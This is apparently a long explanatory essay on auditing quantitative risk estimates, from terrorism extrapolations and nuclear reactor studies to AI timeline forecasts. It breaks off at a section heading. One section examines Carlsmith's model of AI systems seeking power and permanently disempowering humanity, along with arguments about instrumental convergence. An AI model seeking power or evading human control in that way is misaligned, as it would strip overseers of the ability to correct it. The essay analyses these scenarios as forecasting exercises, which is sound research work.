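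The extinction figure can be reconstructed from their numbers. Their "status quo" scenario has 2,000 deadly attacks a year, or 100,000 in fifty years. About 8.3% of deadly attacks kill at least 10 people, which gives roughly 8,300 attacks of that size. With x at 8 billion, the formula gives each of these about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of killing everyone, so the total chance across all 8,300 is about 3 in a billion.

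Clauset and Woodard also fitted two curves that bend downwards, the stretched exponential and the lognormal, and could not distinguish either from the power law using the record. For the chance of at least one attack as large as the one on New York in those forty years, the power law gave 30%, the stretched exponential 19% and the lognormal 11%. All three estimates support their conclusion that the attack was not a freak event.

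But human extinction would kill about 3 million times as many people as the attack on New York, and small differences between curves grow over that range. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time. For the two bends, the curve starts out matching the power law at 10 deaths, then bends smoothly, just enough to match one of the alternatives at 2,749 deaths.

| Curve | Chance of extinction within fifty years, per billion |
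|---|---|
| Power law, α = 2.4 | 3 |
| Power law, α = 2.3 | 22 |
| Power law, α = 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Power law, α = 2.0 | 10,000 |
| Bend that matches the stretched exponential at 2,749 deaths | 0.002 |
| Bend that matches the lognormal at 2,749 deaths | 0.000001 |

Using an exponent of 2.3 or 2.5 moves the estimate about eightfold in either direction, which is roughly the effect chance variation in the data could have. A bend too slight to detect in the record lowers the estimate by a factor of more than a thousand, or more than a million. So the estimate depends mostly on its assumptions, even though it is based on thousands of attacks.

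The exponent of 2.0 depends on which attacks are counted. In an earlier analysis of the same database, *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) found an exponent of around 2 for the years before 1998 and around 2.5 afterwards. They thought the exponent differed probably because the database held few domestic attacks before 1998 and many more from then on.

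Statisticians also disagreed about the original, much shorter extrapolation. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) criticised predictions of rare events that use only previous history. In their *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2014) answered that the sizes of attacks follow a strikingly regular pattern worldwide, which suggests that frequent small attacks can help predict large ones. This is a reasonable defence of extrapolating to an attack six times deadlier than the next largest on record, but not to one that kills everybody, because nothing in the record shows how such an attack would work.

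A similar extrapolation for a different set of attacks gives a completely different answer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered terrorism with chemical and biological weapons. They assumed one attack a year and a power law with an exponent of 1.5, which puts the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people at

(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014.

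They also assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction, which gives a risk of 1.4 in a million a year, or about 70 in a million over fifty years. That is about 25,000 times the figure for all terrorism, even though chemical and biological attacks are a tiny part of terrorism.

The exponent apparently comes from a fit that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch made to 19 attacks. They counted injuries as well as deaths, and warned that their total for the largest attack, the Tokyo sarin attack, was too high. Changing the exponent by its standard error of 0.2 could change the result almost ninetyfold in either direction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie fairly described their own method as naive and the result as a rough first guess. Quoting the 1.4 in a million without that description is misleading.

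### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

Very low estimates need another check, because there may be a mistake in the reasoning that produced them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really conditional on the argument being sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

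Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1 in 10,000 if it were. Multiplying these two numbers gives 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's own figure, so the total risk is about 1 in 10 million. If the report had given 1 in a trillion instead, the total would have been almost the same. Ord and colleagues use an example in which the risk given a flaw is 1 in 1,000, which makes the total just over 1 in a million.

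Their main case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Its physicists published no probability for this. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of the danger, gave a figure of less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is that reliable, so a reader who accepted every step would still have to base their own estimate almost entirely on the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

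Retractions and medication errors give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and one statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so Ord and colleagues treat retraction rates as a lower limit on the rate of serious errors. In hospitals, about 1 to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though such errors can kill patients. Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable rate for mistakes in a simple calculation.

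The chance of a mistake also grows with the number of steps in an analysis. A safety analysis for an earlier American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, took about thirty steps to show that the risk of one kind of disaster was below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation from errors in the model and in the theory behind it. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

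The other input, the risk if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate because nobody has data on how often disasters follow flawed safety arguments. One option is to use the probability that seemed reasonable before anyone made the argument. This is a prior, and trying different values for it will show how much the final estimate depends on it.

A flaw doesn't have to mean that the danger is greater, either. The argument for the earlier accelerator relied partly on the fact that the Earth and Moon had survived similar natural collisions. After the machine had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers would find a record of survival even if such disasters were common, because nobody would be left to observe a destroyed planet. They repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and their corrected limit on the risk was even lower,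 at 1 in a trillion a year.

Ord and colleagues also used the formula in reverse. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the chance of disaster if it is flawed must be below 0.15%. They thought nobody should assume a value that low without an argument for it. Presenting the result this way is useful because it replaces a guess with a threshold that physicists can argue about.

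Ord and colleagues answer the objection that, by this reasoning, nothing could ever be safe because there is always some chance of error. They reply that independent arguments reduce that chance. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, although real arguments usually share some theory, so the gain is smaller. They add that a harmless act such as dropping a pencil needs no special analysis, because there is no known way for it to destroy the world and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

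The adjustment raises the estimate only when the risk if the model is wrong is higher than the model's original figure. If a model puts the risk from AI at 10%, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is wrong and that the risk would then be 1%, the adjusted estimate falls to 7.3%.

### Starting from what the data alone imply

An analyst can also begin with no assumptions, work out the widest range that the data allow, and then add assumptions one at a time. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach since the late 1980s. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains it with missing data. For any event, the overall rate is

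rate among observed cases × share observed + rate among missing cases × share missing.

The rate among missing cases could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range for the overall rate is exactly as wide as the share of cases that are missing. Collecting more data does not narrow this range if the same share of the new cases is missing.

Manski and Molinari (2020) applied this early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested 0.5% of its population, and 19.5% of those tests were positive. Medical experts thought positive results were almost always right but many negative ones were wrong, so Manski and Molinari assumed that all the positives were correct and that 10 to 40% of people with a negative result were infected. The table starts with these assumptions. The last two rows are calculated from their figures to show the effect of stronger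 assumptions.

| Assumption about infections | Share of Illinois infected |
|---|---|
| None about untested people | 0.1% to 99.8% |
| Untested people are no more likely to be infected than tested people | 0.1% to 52% |
| As above, and 25 to 50% of infected people have no symptoms | 0.2% to 52% |
| Untested people are exactly as likely to be infected as tested people | 28% to 52% |
| As above, and every test result is correct | 19.5% |

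The assumption in the second row nearly halves the range, and it is easy to defend because doctors were mostly testing people who had symptoms or had been near someone infected. The third row uses a guess by Anthony Fauci, then the most prominent American official on infectious diseases, who said he had no scientific data for it. The guess barely changes the range. The final row gives a precise answer only because it falsely assumes that the state tested people at random and that the tests never failed.

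Ten times as many tests under the same rules would have left 95% of the population untested, so the starting range would still have been about 95 percentage points wide. Manski and Molinari recommended testing people at random instead, which would have replaced the most important assumption with data.

They also criticise the usual kind of sensitivity analysis, in which an analyst tries several strong assumptions in turn. If none of them is realistic, the spread of answers doesn't show what a careful person should believe. Swapping priors has the same problem, since Beta(1, 1) and Beta(1, 999) might both describe the chemical plant poorly, and the true risk need not lie between the estimates they give.

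The standard complaint about bounds is that they are too wide to use. The statistician William Cochran considered them for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but abandoned them for that reason, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). The textbook adds that when researchers use bounds to estimate the average effect of a treatment, the range often includes zero, so the bounds alone don't show whether the treatment helps or harms. It still describes bounds as powerful when combined with other assumptions.

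Manski argues that a wide range is an honest result. Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions, but fewer people have reason to believe those conclusions, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. He is right that a narrower range isn't an improvement if it comes from a false assumption.

We have observed none of the relevant outcomes for human extinction by 2100, so the data alone allow any probability from 0 to 100%. That doesn't make every figure equally sensible, but someone who publishes an estimate of 3% should be able to list the assumptions that narrowed the full range to that number and say roughly how much each contributed.

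### Grading the inputs

Two inputs can have the same range even if one comes from careful measurement and the other from a guess. In 1990 Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation called NUSAP to record the difference. The letters stand for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Scientists usually report the first three, as in "5 metres, give or take 1". The assessment is a judgment of how reliable the result is. The pedigree describes how people obtained the number, typically with grades from 0 to 4 for criteria such as the quality of the evidence, the rigour of the method and whether anyone has checked the result independently.

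Another estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie shows why this is useful. They started from a detailed risk assessment of laboratory research on dangerous viruses, which put the chance that an accident in the United States causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse, as the assessment suggested, and multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction or something comparable. The result was 1.6 to 80 in 100 million a year.

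The top of that range is fifty times the bottom. All of the spread comes from the risk assessment, because the other inputs are single numbers, so a variance calculation would attribute 100% of the uncertainty to the best-researched input. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe the 1 in 10,000 figure as somewhat arbitrary, though they meant it to be conservative. On a pedigree scale, that figure would score 0 or 1 for evidence, while the risk assessment might score 2 or 3. If the figure were uncertain by a factor of 100 in either direction, it would account for about 85% of the variance.

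Grades are judgments, and two reviewers may disagree about whether an input should get a 1 or a 2. But grades are hard to replace, because no calculation can show that an author has left out a range.

### What the tests miss

An analyst can pass most of these tests by considering too few alternatives. If everyone who works on a problem shares a prior, nobody will think to try a different one. Sobol indices divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs, so they can't account for a route to disaster that the model leaves out.

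Measuring how much of a risk estimate comes from assumptions is particularly difficult for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that risk assessment in the nuclear and aerospace industries assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. General-purpose AI systems have too many uses in too many settings for anyone to do that. Experts also disagree about how to structure the scenarios and what numbers to put in them.

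An estimate can also do well on most of the tests and still be badly wrong. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His inputs had a decent pedigree, and varying them within reason would not have changed the answer much. But nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, and the true age is more than a hundred times greater. Ord and colleagues' formula allows for this kind of mistake, but a reader in Kelvin's time would have had no good way to know how much to allow.

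## Checking an estimate made by multiplying steps

Many estimates of the risk from AI split a disaster into steps, give each step a probability on the condition that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three steps,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The formula is always correct, so any error comes from the choice of steps or from the numbers people give them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

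*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance that humanity permanently loses power to AI systems by 2070. It considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and can work out what gaining power would let them do. Each of its six premises assumes that the earlier ones are true.

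1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. High-impact failures: some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
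5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. Catastrophe: the loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity (95%).

The product is 5.1%. An existential catastrophe in this sense doesn't have to kill anyone, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the tournament's median estimates for extinction.

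Nobody measured any of the six inputs. Carlsmith based the first on his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on research at his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy. He supported the other five with arguments. For example, he gave disempowerment only a 40% chance because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from a total loss of control. He called the numbers unstable and wrote that his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

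Small changes to the probability of every premise have a large combined effect. If each is ten percentage points lower, the product is 1.6%. If each is ten points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the product is 12.7%. The second result is about eight times the first, yet few people could explain why a premise deserves 40% rather than 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high values gave a range of about 1% to 40%.

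In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value would have been enough to produce that change. For example, 40% would become 46%, and 65% would become about 75%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report from twelve people, who also gave their own probabilities. Their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, and half were 2% or lower. The forecasting company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises, as Carlsmith (2023) describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table compares the original figures with the superforecasters' medians and the answers of two reviewers, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the philosopher David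 Thorstad.

| Premise | Original report | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
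| Overall estimate given | 5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's, although they almost agree about timelines and agree exactly about catastrophe. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for 82% of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Someone who saw only the two overall estimates would not know to ask about those two steps.

Thorstad's review asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all find it useful to seek power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the leading defences of this claim and concludes that none supports a version strong enough for the argument that depends on it. That is a serious objection, but weak arguments for a premise are not strong evidence that it is false, so a figure as low as 0.1% needs a separate defence.

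The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than Carlsmith did, and the last three much less likely. Some of that gap has little to do with forecasting because, as Carlsmith points out, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe is largely an ethical question. They gave that premise 40% and he gave it 95%, which makes their product less than half what it would be with his figure. The question's wording also affected their estimate. They answered 6% when asked about existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI arrives by 2070.

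Carlsmith's estimate depends mostly on its assumptions. Progress in AI mainly affects the probabilities assigned to the timelines and incentives premises. The product would have roughly doubled, to 9.9%, if progress had made both premises certain, and dropped to 2.4% if progress had stalled and the timelines premise had fallen to 30%. Those results differ by a factor of about four, while the reviewers' estimates, even without the two highest and the two lowest, run from 0.4% to 30%, a factor of 75. Experiments on how AI systems behave could also change the probability assigned to the alignment premise, but only if people agree on what the results imply for more capable systems.

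### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes some of his reasons. Trump was exceptionally unpopular with independent voters and had once supported abortion rights, so Silver expected the party to go to great lengths to stop him. titotal quotes the calculation, which gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the race. Multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%, which Silver rounded up to 2%.

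Trump won. Silver later wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*.

The later stages are a better test of a 2% forecast than the final result, because one result can't show that the forecast was bad. On Silver's figures, Trump would still have had only a 25% chance after surviving four stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the website Arbital, says prediction markets put his chance at about 75% at that point.

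The likely mistake was to treat the stages as independent. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, who survives each stage with a probability of 90%, or a weak one, who survives each with a probability of 10%. Taken alone, every stage then looks like a coin toss. But the chance of surviving all six is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ = 27%.

Surviving the first stage is evidence that he is strong, so the chance of surviving the second rises to 82%. The chance is 89% for the third stage and about 90% for each stage after that.

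*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from the New England Complex Systems Institute, adds that every candidate faces difficulties. If each of the seventeen major candidates had needed to win six coin tosses, their chances of nomination would have added up to little more than a quarter, even though somebody was going to be nominated.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make an outcome look unlikely by listing stages on the way to it and multiplying their probabilities. He used Silver's article as an example. The most important error on his list, which Kaufman (2016) quotes in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, is failing to use conditional probabilities. When Silver estimated Trump's chance of collecting delegates the following spring, he was probably picturing the Trump of August 2015, when he should have pictured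 a Trump who had already won the early contests.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. If the correct probability for each of six steps is 95%, the product is 74%, but a cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets 38%.

The number of steps can change the estimate. Suppose a forecaster splits a step with a probability of 60% into three smaller ones. Each needs a probability of about 84% for their product to stay at 60%. If the forecaster gives each one 75% because that sounds reasonable, the product falls to 42%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new.

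A list of steps can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For instance, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases. The product is a lower bound only if the six probabilities are right or too low.

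The table of reviews gives some idea of how large these errors are. The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their median probabilities for the premises, although the product of a group's medians need not equal its overall estimate. Kokotajlo's answers avoid that problem because they come from one person, but his overall estimate was still one and a half times the product of his probabilities. He may have been including routes that the premises leave out. Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three premises and again got about 5%, but this is a weak test because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

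*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains the opposite mistake, in which a long list of alternative routes can inflate a probability. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total risk of 40%. If each deserves only 0.5%, the total is 5%. Nate Soares, the reviewer with the highest estimate, thought that it was survival that required many things to go right. Someone who lists five such things and gives each an 80% chance will put the chance of survival at 33%, but that estimate depends just as much on the list.

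*The Multiple Stage Fallacy* goes too far in advising readers never to reason in stages. titotal points out that long campaigns do stop most outsiders, and that ignoring the stages would have led people to overrate earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, whose popularity was brief. A forecaster who guesses the final answer directly still relies on steps, but nobody else can inspect them. It is better to estimate the outcome both directly and in stages, and to explain any difference.

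### Distributions instead of single numbers

A single number for each step doesn't show how unsure people are about it. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates (2022), whose background is in health economics, tried to include that uncertainty. Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums where people discuss AI risk. The steps were close to Carlsmith's, but the questions assumed that AGI is invented and set no deadline for the catastrophe. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

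The product was below 3% in about half of the runs. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. Bates summarised all the runs with the geometric mean of the odds, which came to 1.6%. Calculating it involves converting each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplying the n odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability.

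The ordinary average of Bates's runs was 9.6%, and the drop to 1.6% comes entirely from taking the geometric mean instead. Using distributions did not produce the low figure by itself, because if the steps are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, however wide the distributions are.

Readers of the essay objected to that choice, and an example shows why. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two urns a ball is drawn from. Half the balls in one urn are red, and 1 in 10,000 are red in the other. A bet that pays $1 if the ball is red has a fair price of about 25 cents, the ordinary average of the two chances. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1 cent, and anyone who sold many such bets at that price would lose heavily. Bates described the runs as worlds we might be living in, so the ordinary average gives the right betting price for them, though the geometric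 mean can be a sensible way to pool several people's forecasts of the same event.

Another problem is that picking each step's probability from a different respondent can lower the average result. Imagine that one person gives each of six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several low answers. Bates checked for this effect by multiplying each respondent's own answers.

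| Treatment of the survey answers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Ask for the overall risk directly, take the geometric mean of the odds | 23.2% |
| Take the geometric mean of the odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, take the ordinary average | 9.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
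| Mix answers from different people, take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

All six figures come from one survey, and the highest is more than fourteen times the lowest. The figure in the top row is ten times the one in the fifth, which uses the same kind of average. So the respondents, like the superforecasters, gave much higher answers when they estimated the risk directly than when they estimated it in steps.

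Bates is right that the spread matters for decisions. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth spending a lot to find out which, and Bates recommended that funders do so.

### A forecast with plenty of data

Of Carlsmith's premises, the one about timelines is the one we can learn most about from data. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a human expert an hour. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, built a model on these measurements and described it in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose all of its human software engineers than stop using it.

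A simplified version of the calculation is

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon).

Suppose AI systems can reliably do one-hour tasks today, and the milestone requires tasks that take a working year, or 2,000 hours. The length of the tasks they can reliably do then has to double about 11 times.

| Assumptions | Months to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 4 months, one year required | 44 |
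| Doubles every 5.5 months, one year required | 60 |
| Doubles every 4 months, three years required | 50 |
| First doubling takes 4 months, each later one takes 10% less time than the last, one year required | 27 |

METR's measurement of the present horizon is imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than 14 months if each doubling takes four months. METR had few very long tasks and often had to guess how long a human would need for them.

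The doubling time also comes from measurements, but it depends on which years the forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Eleven doublings take about four years at 135 days each and more than six years at 210.

The required horizon and how much the doublings will speed up are both judgments. The forecasters admit that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough, since coding jobs may need abilities that the tests don't measure.

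The forecasts moved three times in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. With newer results from METR, he shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon required at 80% reliability from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simplified calculation, that judgment alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

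In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The simple version of the speed-up method subtracts one from the speed-up and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the remainder doubled every 5 months, and that the milestone required a speed-up of 20. That gives

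5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months.

A METR study had found a present speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. The estimate is 33 months starting from 1.2 and 13 months starting from 4.

Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, speed-up and revenue methods gave almost the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the main inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate measurements would be.

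The latest change came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Their August model gave this a chance of less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. They now expect a later milestone to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. At that milestone, a company would choose AI researchers over a team of the world's best human ones. Kokotajlo had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

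They also reran the model and kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration of 1.7, which gave a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date depends on a small share of the simulations, and the model had just made a poor prediction that its builders could not explain, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact month.

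Even so, new evidence moved this forecast by about a year in less than three months, and we will soon know whether it was right. Neither is true of Carlsmith's disempowerment premise. Setting his timelines premise to 100% would raise his overall estimate only from 5.1% to 7.9%.

### A short checklist

1. Does each probability assume that all the earlier steps have happened? Picture the world at that point before judging the next step.
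2. How far does the product move if every step goes up or down by ten points?
3. Does the answer change when you merge some steps or split others?
4. What other routes lead to the same outcome, and what steps would someone with the opposite view have listed?
5. What does the forecaster say when asked for the overall probability directly? If it differs from the product, which step explains the gap?
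6. If the steps have distributions, did the author allow for links between them, and which average produced the headline figure?
7. Which steps could new data change, and how far would the product move if they became certain?

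## Checking a risk model whose inputs are expert judgments

Carlsmith supplied all six of his probabilities himself. In a larger model, analysts can split a danger into dozens of parts, use records where they exist and ask several experts about the rest. Nuclear engineers built such a model in the 1970s, and the faults reviewers found in it are a good guide to what can go wrong in models of AI risk.

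### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1975, American commercial water-cooled reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a meltdown, in which the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. That record could not show how rare meltdowns were. Even if every reactor had a 1.5% chance of a meltdown each year, there would have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 200 years. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the risks therefore "had to be estimated, rather than measured".

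About 60 people, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, spent three years on the study. They combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. Each path through the tree is a different accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. These are joined by an AND gate if all of them must happen, or by an OR gate if any one is enough. The fault tree ends at parts such as pumps and valves, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission devoted an appendix to data on how often parts fail.

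Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling has two pumps that each fail to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 10,000, and the fuel melts once in 10 million years. Engineers can reach that figure without seeing a meltdown, because burst pipes and failed pumps are common enough to count.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten is what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which something such as a flood or a maintenance mistake disables both pumps. Both pumps then fail about 1 time in 900, and the fuel melts about once in 900,000 years, eleven times as often as before. Nobody can work out how frequent common-cause failures are from the failure rate of a single pump.

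The study estimated that, with 100 plants running, an American's yearly chance of being killed by a reactor accident was 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 2 million for lightning. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at a factor of five in either direction.

### What the reviewers found in 1978

In 1977 the commission asked seven specialists with differing views on nuclear safety to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called it a conscientious and honest effort and judged the method sound. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. They were certain that its error ranges were too narrow but could not say by how much.

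The reviewers gave several reasons. Many accident sequences lacked adequate data, and the study had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. Some of its statistical methods were wrong. The reviewers also did not believe its conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added almost nothing to the risk. They pointed out that no set of trees can be complete, so analysts can only try to show that whatever they left out adds little to the risk.

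Other faults made the estimate too high. For example, the study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, and it often used the cautious values that regulators prefer. Lewis and colleagues could not tell which set of errors was larger. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts had struggled to check them.

Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error ranges 13 times too narrow. EPRI is the research institute of the American electricity industry, which had an interest in the conclusion that the average was too high.

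The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then said it did not regard the study's overall risk figure as reliable, in a statement quoted by WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. In a short history of itself, the commission notes that the study had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part in the accident. Lewis and colleagues had already complained that the commission was neglecting these findings.

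So the study had identified the right weak points, even though nobody could defend its overall figure. A single accident is limited evidence, but it fits the reviewers' advice. They recommended using the method to identify how accidents could unfold and to set upper or lower bounds, but generally advised against using it for absolute probabilities without adequate data and a way to quantify the uncertainty.

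### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risk, published a similar method for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its six steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies them to cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. The team combined types of attacker, target and attack, and kept nine combinations, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
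2. Build a model of each one, with four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate the baseline, meaning the value of each factor when attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of what AI can do. The team used two sets of test tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
5. Estimate the uplift. Experts say what each factor would become if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
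6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation. Each run uses one expert's answers throughout, so a pessimist's high figures stay together.

The calculation at the centre of each model is

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each stage, because every stage in the model has to succeed. An attack has up to 14 kinds of stage.

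In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would rise to about $51 million. An expert who gives four modest answers may not realise that together they imply a fivefold increase.

### Which inputs anyone measured
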